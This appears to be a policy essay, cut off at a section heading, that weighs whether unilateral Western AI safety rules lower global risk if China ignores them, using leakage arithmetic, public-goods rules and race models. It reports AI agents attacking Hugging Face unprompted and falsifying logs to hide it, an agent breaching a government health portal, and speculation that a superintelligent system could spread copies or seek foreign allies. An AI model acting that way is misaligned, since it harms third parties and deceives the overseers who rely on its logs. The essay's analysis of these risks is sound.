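# Can Western AI safety policy reduce global risk if China and other states do not follow it?

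## The objection and the proposals it is aimed at

Since 2023, scientists, legislators and some AI companies have proposed ways to slow or regulate the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these proposals are motivated by the fear that people could use AI systems to do enormous harm, for example by making biological weapons, and the fear that the systems could act against their operators' intentions in ways nobody can reliably stop, which researchers call loss of control. A common reply in Washington is that China and other states will ignore whatever Western countries decide, so Western restraint will either change nothing or give a rival the lead.

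On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the industry to slow down (Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he thought this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was an incident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work has time to keep up.

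President Donald Trump gave his answer the next day, to reporters in Ireland. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, adding that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He did not reject every rule. ChinaTechNews' *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) has him conceding that "we can put guardrails", and also arguing that winning would itself help to address the risks. A day later he was harsher. In posts that Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* reproduces, he called the opposition to AI and data centres a conspiracy and said that only China was happy about it. (Beijing, for its part, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".)

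Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the point more briefly four days before the essay came out, saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). At the same event, he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*).

### Frontier models, compute and open weights

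A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. After each batch of data, the computers adjust the parameters slightly so that the program does better on the next. Training needs large numbers of specialised chips working together in data centres. Compute is the processing power those chips supply, both to train a model and to run it for its users. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a speaker recalls the Biden administration's guiding theory that a model gets better as more compute goes into it.

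If that theory is right, a government can influence who builds frontier models by controlling chips, which are physical goods and much easier to stop at a border than ideas. This approach is called compute governance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is hostile to it, traces American restrictions on China partly to this idea and partly to a wider enthusiasm in Washington for "choke point" technologies.

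Some developers keep their models' trained parameters private and let customers use the models over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Anyone with enough hardware can run and alter an open-weight model, including by removing its safeguards, and nobody can recall it once people have copied it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) gives the example of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and cites a *Fortune* magazine figure that Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of the previous year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of such models.

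### Four kinds of proposal

"China won't pause" is an objection to an American pause, but officials and commentators use it against a much wider range of proposals, which fall into four kinds.

- Appeals are open letters and public statements. They ask somebody to act, and bind nobody.
- Domestic rules bind the developers in one state. They are the clearest case of a unilateral measure, meaning a rule, pause or safety practice that one state or its firms adopt whatever others do.
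- Controls on what rivals can obtain include chip export controls (legal limits on selling advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, or remote access to them). They also include protection against the theft of models and against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.
- International agreements commit several states to the same limits, usually with some form of verification, the means by which the parties check that the others are keeping the agreement.

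Although the administration rejects a slowdown, it has restrained American developers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks in 2026 so that the company could comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials concluded that its capabilities were like those that had led to the action against Anthropic. Trump boasted of such interventions in the post where he dismissed guardrails.

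So far, agreements exist mostly as proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and halt dangerous research while letting people keep using current, safe applications. Verification is central to the draft because the parties do not trust each other. In July 2026, another group recommended that the two countries agree on a "verified slowdown". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread development that might otherwise take a single year over perhaps a decade.

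### What the appeals ask for

People raise the objection most readily against appeals, because a letter by American scientists seems unlikely to influence the Chinese government. The demands in these appeals are more varied than that example suggests.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then a new OpenAI model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to "include all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It also wanted governments to track large pools of computing power. The letter has more than 31,000 signatures. Looking back in 2026, Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about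 the dangers of stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are different enough that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and several AI professors from Chinese universities. The statement proposes no policy, though the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the release that the problem would require global action.

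The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, went much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed. The institute's newsletter lists among them Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The text does not specify which governments should impose the prohibition, or how. In a comment collected in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell denied that it was a ban in the usual sense and read it as a requirement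 for adequate safety measures.

On 28 July 2026 the people building the models issued their own appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough tally, using headcounts from LinkedIn, that puts signatories at only about 4 per cent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also notes that a little under half of all signatures came from Anthropic.

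The letter's signatories want the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but despite the letter's name, they are not yet asking anyone to slow down. They also disagree about whether anyone should. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites a Google employee who thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but who signed because a planned response would be better than a panicked one.

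Amodei's essay, six weeks later, set out three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access, much like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
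2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with close attention to verifying compliance.

According to The Indian Express, his third step would begin with narrow agreements, such as agreements to ban AI help with biological weapons and to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement could come later. He considers a full global pause unlikely. He also wants tighter controls on chips and distillation, and he does not want American companies to slow down so much that Chinese ones overtake them. His essay therefore contains proposals of all four kinds, and he shares much of Trump's concern about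 China.

In September 2026, the legislators behind three American states' frontier AI laws wrote to the labs, asking them to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). They made the request because they thought AI was likely to move faster than legislation, but they did not regard the framework as a substitute for government action.

These appeals do take other countries into account. The July letter asks for an international effort, and Amodei makes one his last step. The pause letter covers "all key actors", and the extinction statement speaks of a global priority. Only the superintelligence statement doesn't specify which countries it covers, but a prohibition observed by just one country would hardly achieve its purpose.

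### The objection in five premises

The objection is older than the current models. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fear of losing an AI race to China emerged in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Trump and Bessent compress the argument into a sentence or two. Written out, it runs like this:

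1. A catastrophe caused by AI built in one country would harm all countries.
2. A state that restrains its developers loses ground to states that do not.
3. Rivals, above all China, can build equally dangerous systems.
4. They will not restrain themselves because Western publics, scientists or firms ask them to.
5. No agreement could be reached that they would keep.

Therefore Western proposals cannot lower global risk, and may raise it.

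Supporters of a slowdown accept much of this objection. They stress that the danger is shared, which is why they compare AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They also accept that whoever slows down first is at a disadvantage. The July letter describes "each company—and country" as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would do better if everyone held back, but each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do.

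Bessent's version of the claim that rivals can build equally dangerous systems does not require China to catch up with the United States. El Balad's *US Treasury Secretary: Warnings of AI Risks "Exaggerated and Unhelpful"* reports an interview in which he said that Chinese models were strong, though weaker than American ones, and warned of models with 80 or 90 per cent of American capabilities becoming available anywhere in the world without safeguards. Whether such models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe depends on the kind of catastrophe.

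The premise about agreements is the most contested. Amodei thinks the incentive to break a broad agreement on the pace of AI could be enormous, so he wants any deal either to have strong verification or to be so limited that cheating would not give one side a decisive military advantage. Scher and colleagues share this distrust and conclude that negotiators should design first-rate verification from the outset. Neither claims that no agreement could hold.

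### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The objection is ambiguous between two conclusions. The weak one is that Western measures are not sufficient: even if every Western developer behaved perfectly, a disaster could still begin somewhere else. The strong one is that they are useless or harmful. Bessent's sentence needs the strong one, since "not sufficient" is no reason to refrain from doing something. (Seatbelts are not sufficient either.)

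Suppose all five premises are true and the United States makes its developers test every frontier model for dangerous behaviour before using it. A Chinese developer may skip the tests, and an accident in China would hurt Americans too, so the American law is not sufficient. Showing that it is useless would require showing that the danger from abroad grows by as much as the danger at home shrinks. Leakage is the amount of a unilateral measure's benefit that is lost because activity or risk rises elsewhere in response. A measure is useless if leakage equals its benefit, and harmful if leakage exceeds it. None of the five premises gives an amount. "Loses ground" could mean two weeks or three years, and "can build" does not specify a date.

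Nuclear power is a rough comparison. A neighbouring country may run its reactors badly and refuse all advice, and a meltdown there can spread fallout across the border, but that doesn't mean a country should stop inspecting its own reactors. One difference is that inspecting reactors does not push a neighbour to build faster, whereas slower AI development in the United States might encourage China to race for first place. Anyone who relies on that effect would have to show that it exists and estimate its size.

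Trump wrote that the United States is leading every other country "by a lot", which makes the strong conclusion harder to support. If he is right, the most capable systems of the near future will be American and subject to American rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also came from an American company.

The premises also bear differently on the four kinds of proposal. The July letter is addressed to Washington, so the premise that Beijing will not heed Western scientists does not count against it. Chip export controls are meant to prevent China from building equally dangerous systems, so an objector cannot simply assume that China can build them when arguing against the controls. The first four premises together make a fairly good case for an international agreement, because if the danger is shared and nobody will stop alone, the obvious thing to try is stopping together. The objection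 to agreements therefore depends entirely on the fifth premise.

Some people who press the objection do not seem to hold the strong conclusion consistently. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the labs that he supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify it, and that they should stop pretending they needed permission. Bessent likewise said that executives who want a slowdown should slow down. If every leading American lab took this advice, the effect on the American lead would be the same as if a law had required the slowdown. Both men may expect few labs to take it.

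The strong conclusion probably appeals because of a sixth premise, that a Chinese lead would itself be the catastrophe. Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" comes close to stating it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine, which holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others. The paper contrasts it with the extinction doctrine, which predicts that humanity will lose control of such a system whoever builds it. The two camps largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but differ on whether its builders could keep control of it. If they could, coming second might be a disaster and a slowdown that gives up the lead could be a grave mistake, but if they could not, nobody would win the race.

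If one gives weight to both possibilities, as Amodei does, the question becomes how much safety a given delay adds and how much it shortens the lead. Even so, a loss of American primacy is not the same as a rise in global risk. Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, said in the same week as Bessent's speech that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and concluded that China must push forward.

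## Which risks one country can lower on its own

The objection's first premise, that a catastrophe caused by AI built in one country would harm all countries, is plausible for the worst cases. An engineered pandemic would cross borders, and so would an AI system that copied itself through the internet. The premise is often false for lesser harms, since a wave of fraud or a power cut may stay in the country where it began. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the path to a global catastrophe into stages (something goes wrong, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, recovery fails) and warn that evidence for one stage is not evidence for the others.

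Even where the premise is true, it only concerns where the harm occurs. What a country can do about the danger depends on where the danger starts and whether one country's precautions still help when others take none.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of what everybody contributed. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, everybody gets the smallest amount that anyone contributes, and under a best-shot rule, everybody gets the largest. If three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, the sum is 16, the weakest link is 2 and the best shot is 9. If the middle country then raises its contribution from 5 to 8, the amount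 available rises by 3 units under the sum rule and stays the same under the other two.

The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to relations between states in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cutting greenhouse gases follows the sum rule, because it makes no difference where the cuts happen. Eradicating a disease follows the weakest-link rule, because the whole effort fails if one country doesn't eliminate it. The knowledge of how to make polio vaccines was a best-shot good. A private American foundation paid for it, and the whole world now uses it. Anomaly's 2009 review of Barrett's later book, *Why Cooperate?*, describes a spectrum from goods that need every country's cooperation to goods that one country can supply.

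For some AI risks, safety is a weakest-link good, meaning that the least careful country determines how safe everyone is. People who say that Western rules are useless because China will ignore them assume that all AI risks work this way, but some do not.

| Risk or remedy | Closest rule | What one country can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in domestic laboratories | Sum | Remove its own share of the total |
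| Misuse of domestic models | Sum, until an equally capable model is freely available | Impose safeguards that work until then |
| Theft of domestic models | Weakest link among those holding copies | A great deal, if its own firms hold all the copies |
| Misuse of foreign open-weight models | Weakest link | Little at the source, something through defences |
| Loss of control abroad | Sum | Defend itself and share safety methods |
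| Safety research | Best shot | Supply the knowledge, though not its adoption |

A person who wants to misuse AI can choose which model to use, so if several are good enough to help with a weapon, everyone's protection depends on the one with the fewest safeguards. Accidents are different because nobody chooses where they happen. If a laboratory in San Francisco becomes more careful, a laboratory in Shenzhen does not become more likely to lose control of a system, unless the extra care changes how people in Shenzhen behave.

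### Two countries with a 10 per cent risk each

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two countries has a 10 per cent chance of causing a global AI catastrophe over some period, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that neither country causes one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, so the total risk is 19 per cent.

Now suppose one country imposes strict rules and cuts its own risk to 2 per cent, while the other does nothing. The chance of avoiding disaster rises to 0.98 × 0.9, or 88.2 per cent, so the total risk falls to 11.8 per cent. Most of the remaining risk comes from abroad, so the rules are not sufficient, but they have removed more than a third of the total risk.

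A government can impose a common rule on its own AI firms without foreign agreement, and in one model such a rule lowers risk much more than one laboratory's restraint does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories in one country, each of which gains by arriving first and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. When they race, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A common limit on the share of compute they devote to making models more capable lowers it to 6 per cent, or to 47 per cent if the limit may delay them by no more than a year. Delay helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. Nobody knows how large a reduction a real government could achieve. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not an estimate, and took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting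 group.

The other country may react. If its developers see an opening and take more risks, so that its own figure rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the total is 16.7 per cent. The rules then reduce the total by 2.3 percentage points instead of 7.2. The lost 4.9 points, about 68 per cent of the benefit, are the leakage. Leakage reaches 100 per cent when the foreign risk rises to about 17.3 per cent, because 0.98 × 0.827 brings the chance of escape back to 81 per cent, and any further rise leaves the world less safe than it was without the rules.

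Economists use the word "leakage" in a similar way for pollution. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett describes "trade leakage", in which cutting pollution raises costs for a country's own industry, so dirty production shifts to countries that have not made cuts.

In the example, the foreign risk would have to rise by almost as much as the domestic risk falls to cancel the whole benefit. Rivals could react that strongly, but they will not necessarily take more risks. When one laboratory in Gan's model holds back, the others slow down if the commercial prize is large enough compared with what each firm would be worth without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. The rivals in the model are firms in one country, so the result only suggests how states might react.

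*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading country and a follower, is less encouraging about restraint. If the leader ignores the follower, its best policy is to put 0.06 per cent of its compute into research on stronger models, which lowers its own chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. At that pace the follower overtakes it after about 13.6 months. In a scenario that also counts the follower's risk, the best research share is 2.5 per cent, and the global chance of catastrophe is 57 per cent, of which 33 percentage points come from the follower. Longer delay at home can increase the danger from abroad even before the follower overtakes the leader. Leakage in this model is therefore severe, and a policy that minimises the leader's own risk can be bad for the world. Even so, 2.5 per cent is one-twentieth of the share that Gan's racing laboratories use, so the best policy in this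 model still involves considerable restraint by a country acting alone.

Domestic rules also lower the total risk less when the other country is more dangerous. If the other country's risk is 40 per cent, the same cut at home from 10 to 2 per cent lowers the total only from 46 to 41.2 per cent. If its risk is 90 per cent, the total falls only from 91 to 90.2 per cent. Someone who is nearly certain that Chinese developers will cause a catastrophe should expect little from American safety rules, but should also expect little from winning the race unless winning stops those developers.

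### When the risks are not independent

Real risks are unlikely to be independent of each other. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures may become correlated when important institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. Laboratories in different countries may also build the same flaw into their systems by training them in similar ways.

In the extreme case, a single hidden flaw gives both countries their 10 per cent risk and would cause a disaster in both or in neither. The total risk is 10 per cent, not 19. If one country adds checks that catch the flaw in most cases and cuts its own risk to 2 per cent, the total stays at 10, because the flaw, if present, still causes a disaster abroad. Perfectly correlated risks therefore follow the weakest-link rule exactly. This case supports the objection most strongly, but it also makes research most valuable, because a country that found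 the flaw and published the remedy could remove both risks.

Foreign risk may also depend on domestic risk, because foreign developers copy domestic models by theft or distillation. Suppose that half of the other country's 10 per cent risk comes from such copies. If the first country cuts its own risk to 2 per cent and also prevents the copying, the foreign risk falls to 5 per cent and the total to 6.9 per cent. Leakage is negative here because the measure lowers foreign risk as well as domestic risk.

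### Where the 2026 incidents began

Two incidents in 2026 show that a country's own share of the risk can be considerable. The American state broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models took part in the attack on Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

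The American government could have required OpenAI to contain its agents better during tests, and nothing Beijing did would have made that rule less effective. The Australian government was in the position that American officials fear, because it had no authority over the American laboratory where the trouble started and could only defend its own systems.

Domestic rules can do some good as long as the domestic share of the world's risk is not close to zero, and these incidents are fairly strong evidence that it isn't. They don't show how large the American share is, because the public knows only about incidents that someone disclosed, and similar ones may have gone undisclosed in Chinese laboratories. They were also very far from catastrophic.

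### Measures that help whatever other countries do

A trained model's parameters, or weights, are stored as files, and a thief who copies those files has the model without paying to train it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists some protections, including secure areas of a chip that keep the weights hidden while the model runs, and watermarks or "fingerprints" that help identify copies. Governments could require their own companies to use such protections. A country that secures its models makes it harder for rivals to catch up, so the usual worry about losing ground doesn't apply.

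Good security may also help against loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a superintelligent system could spread copies of itself through the internet, and quotes a suggestion that it might send its code to foreign governments in the hope of finding an ally. Security that stops thieves from getting the weights out of a laboratory will probably also make it harder for a misbehaving system to do so, at least while the system's abilities are limited.

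Incident reporting is useful because governments can't respond to accidents they haven't heard about. Barrett's example is SARS, a respiratory disease that spread around the world in 2003 after the Chinese authorities had kept the outbreak secret. International rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. A government that makes its AI companies report serious incidents learns about dangers in its own laboratories and can warn other developers, including foreign ones. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would each need such a reporting system before either could notify the other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that reports from frontier developers would help researchers understand the risks, and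 expresses concern that some incidents may keep happening even though established practices could prevent them.

Defences against cyberattacks and disease work after something has gone wrong. A hospital with well-protected computers is safer from an American agent, a Chinese agent and an ordinary criminal. Similarly, Barrett points out that no country can keep out every drug-resistant strain of tuberculosis that careless prescribing produces elsewhere, but measures that stop tuberculosis from spreading also stop the resistant kind. He expects governments to spend too little on preventing a bioterrorist attack and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines, because much of the benefit of prevention goes to other countries, while a stockpile protects the country that bought it.

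Defences have limits, though. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent new biological weapons. Other writers want developers to concentrate on forms of AI that help defenders, but nobody yet knows whether that would be enough. Vaccines and software patches would probably do little against a superintelligent system that pursued its goals despite human opposition.

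### Safety research as an export

Published safety methods can reduce risk even in countries that have no safety laws. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligent system, so every state has a reason to share solutions. They point to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Sharing this information made sense even without trust between the two governments, because Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not fire a missile, and the devices did not make the missiles more accurate.

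Safety research is close to a pure best-shot good, so one country could in principle supply it to everyone, though it is less certain that one will. Hirshleifer found that communities tend to underprovide best-shot goods even more than ordinary public goods. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international safety project partly because AI safety may be underfunded by default. The project would publish safety findings while letting member states own or license other commercially valuable inventions.

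Foreign developers also have to use the methods. One country could invent the polio vaccine, but eradicating the disease requires every country. Rendall and colleagues think other states would be likely to adopt a solution to the problem of controlling AI, but they also say that building AI systems without regard for safety is faster and easier. Nuclear locks did not make missiles slower, but an AI safety method could add months to a project or make the model less useful. Few developers in a race may adopt such a method, while one that has little effect on speed or usefulness could spread quickly.

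Leakage occurs here too, since developers may respond to better safety methods by going faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would reduce the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if laboratories kept their old pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels only 26 to 34 per cent of the gain.

### A dangerous model released abroad

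Suppose a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and thousands of people download it before anyone notices. A country that had banned its own companies from releasing such a model would be almost as exposed as one that had not. Rendall and colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations like this, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everybody.

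The country could still prosecute people who misuse the model, order websites within its borders to remove it, and make firms that deploy altered versions liable for the harm, but it could not delete the copies. Gomes thinks restrictions in any single jurisdiction are unlikely to contain open-weight models because people can easily copy them across borders. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and anyone can run the smaller ones on an ordinary computer, where no cloud company can monitor their use.

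Safeguards built into the model would not help much either. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove them in minutes. Other researchers used the service OpenAI offers customers for adjusting its models to compromise a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. An American law could make OpenAI close that gap, but it could not stop someone in another country from removing the safeguards from a copy on their own computer.

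The European Union's AI Act has a related weakness. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold meant to catch the largest systems. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing, so someone can make a model dangerous while staying far below any such threshold.

Gomes goes further and argues that restrictions may push people towards unsupervised tools and foreign providers, which would be another form of leakage. Some of the evidence is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. The survey is good evidence about employees who want help with routine work, but it provides little evidence about whether restricting the most dangerous models would increase the risk of an attack.

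Domestic rules on open-weight models can still delay the release of a dangerous model if the country's own developers would otherwise have released one first. The length of the delay depends on how far behind foreign models are, and the delay helps only if people use it to prepare.

A loss of control in a foreign laboratory is even harder to prevent from outside, because there is no product to ban and perhaps no warning. The Singapore Consensus concludes that coalitions are often better placed than individual countries to deal with AI risks. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* has a chapter on "mutual restraint", in which states agree on what they ought not to do. But a country can also pay to strengthen a weak link elsewhere. Outside aid of about $100 million covered roughly a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox in the countries where it remained, and eradication has saved the world about $1.35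 billion a year. The rich countries that contributed had already eliminated smallpox at home, and they gained because they could stop vaccinating. Helping Chinese laboratories become safer might be a similar bargain for the United States, but China is a rival, and some of what would make its AI safer might also make it more capable.

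## What competition does to caution

The objection's second premise is that a state which restrains its developers loses ground to states that do not. This is almost self-evident wherever restraint slows development. It doesn't follow that the state should race, because racing adds to a danger that the state itself faces. Even a government that cares only about its own citizens therefore has a reason to be careful. How strong that reason is depends partly on what the rival does, and game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, gives a way to work it out.

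### Two states deciding whether to race

In an invented example, two states each decide whether to hold back or race for more powerful AI. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 6. A state that races alone gets 10 and leaves the other with 2. If both race, each gets 4, because they spend heavily and neither gains an advantage. If at least one state races, there is also a probability q of a catastrophe that reduces each state's benefit by 100, including that of a state that held back. The table shows one state's expected benefit after subtracting the expected loss from catastrophe.

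| Chance of catastrophe (q) | Both hold back | It races alone | Only the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 2% | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 10% | 6 | 0 | −8 | −6 |
| 10%, or 20% if both race | 6 | 0 | −8 | −16 |

At 2 per cent, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and get 2 each, although each would get 6 if both held back.

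When q is 10 per cent, a state does better by holding back if its rival holds back (6 instead of 0), and slightly better by racing if its rival races (−6 instead of −8). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, and each is tempted to chase a hare if he doubts the others. Neither state gains by changing course alone when both hold back or when both race, so the result depends on trust. A state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that the other will. If q were 5 per cent, it would need to be about 67 per cent sure.

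In the last row, a second racer doubles the risk, and holding back is best even against a rival that races. Once the other state is racing, the first 10 per cent of risk exists either way, so the choice depends on how much risk a second project adds. Joining the race is worth 2 units here, so it is a mistake if it adds more than 2 percentage points of risk. The second project adds 9 points if the two would fail independently, but nothing if they share the same hidden flaw, in which case joining looks worthwhile.

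If China won't pause, that is therefore a good reason to race in the stag hunt, but not in games where a second project adds much risk of its own. Whether a government should race depends on what it believes about q and about the risk that a second project adds, and the two governments may disagree. Suppose Washington thinks q is 10 per cent and Beijing thinks it is 2 per cent. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington will race too if it thinks a second project adds little risk, though it will expect to be worse off than if nobody had raced. An American pause would not change Beijing's mind in this example, but evidence that the risk was really 10 per cent might.

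Two states can end up racing even if both would prefer restraint. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* applies this idea to AI, where one side's reasonable hedging looks like aggression to the other. The essay notes that even within one government, military planners, intelligence analysts and laboratory scientists have different ideas of what is uncertain. In the stag hunt above, an American speech about winning could lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of American restraint from 40 per cent to 20, and Beijing would then race even though its view of the danger had not changed.

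### Trading safety for speed

Real developers can choose how careful to be, not just whether to race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

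In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The price is an additional risk of ε in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Gain and price balance when

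s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. With two teams at half the enmity it is zero, and it is also zero at full enmity if μ doubles, because dropping precautions then gains a team little compared with differences in skill.

Knowledge makes things worse in this model. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a zero chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is weak gambles. When capabilities are public, strong teams gamble too if a rival is close behind, since the leader can only afford a safety level equal to its margin over the second team divided by e. A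 margin of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half. (When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.)

A bigger lead allows more caution, as people who want to preserve the American lead would expect, but reducing hostility also allows more caution, even if the lead stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. A government can merge projects at home without China's agreement, and merging five teams into two cuts the risk in the simplest case from 80 to 50 per cent. More teams can reduce the risk in one situation, when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

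These results depend on the strong assumptions that only the first AI matters, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the team with the highest score is certain to win. Armstrong and colleagues also build the objection's second premise into their scoring rule, in which each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Their model shows what follows if that premise is true, but it can't confirm the premise, and some precautions, such as protecting an AI model's weights from thieves, may hardly slow a developer down.

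### Followers who might still win

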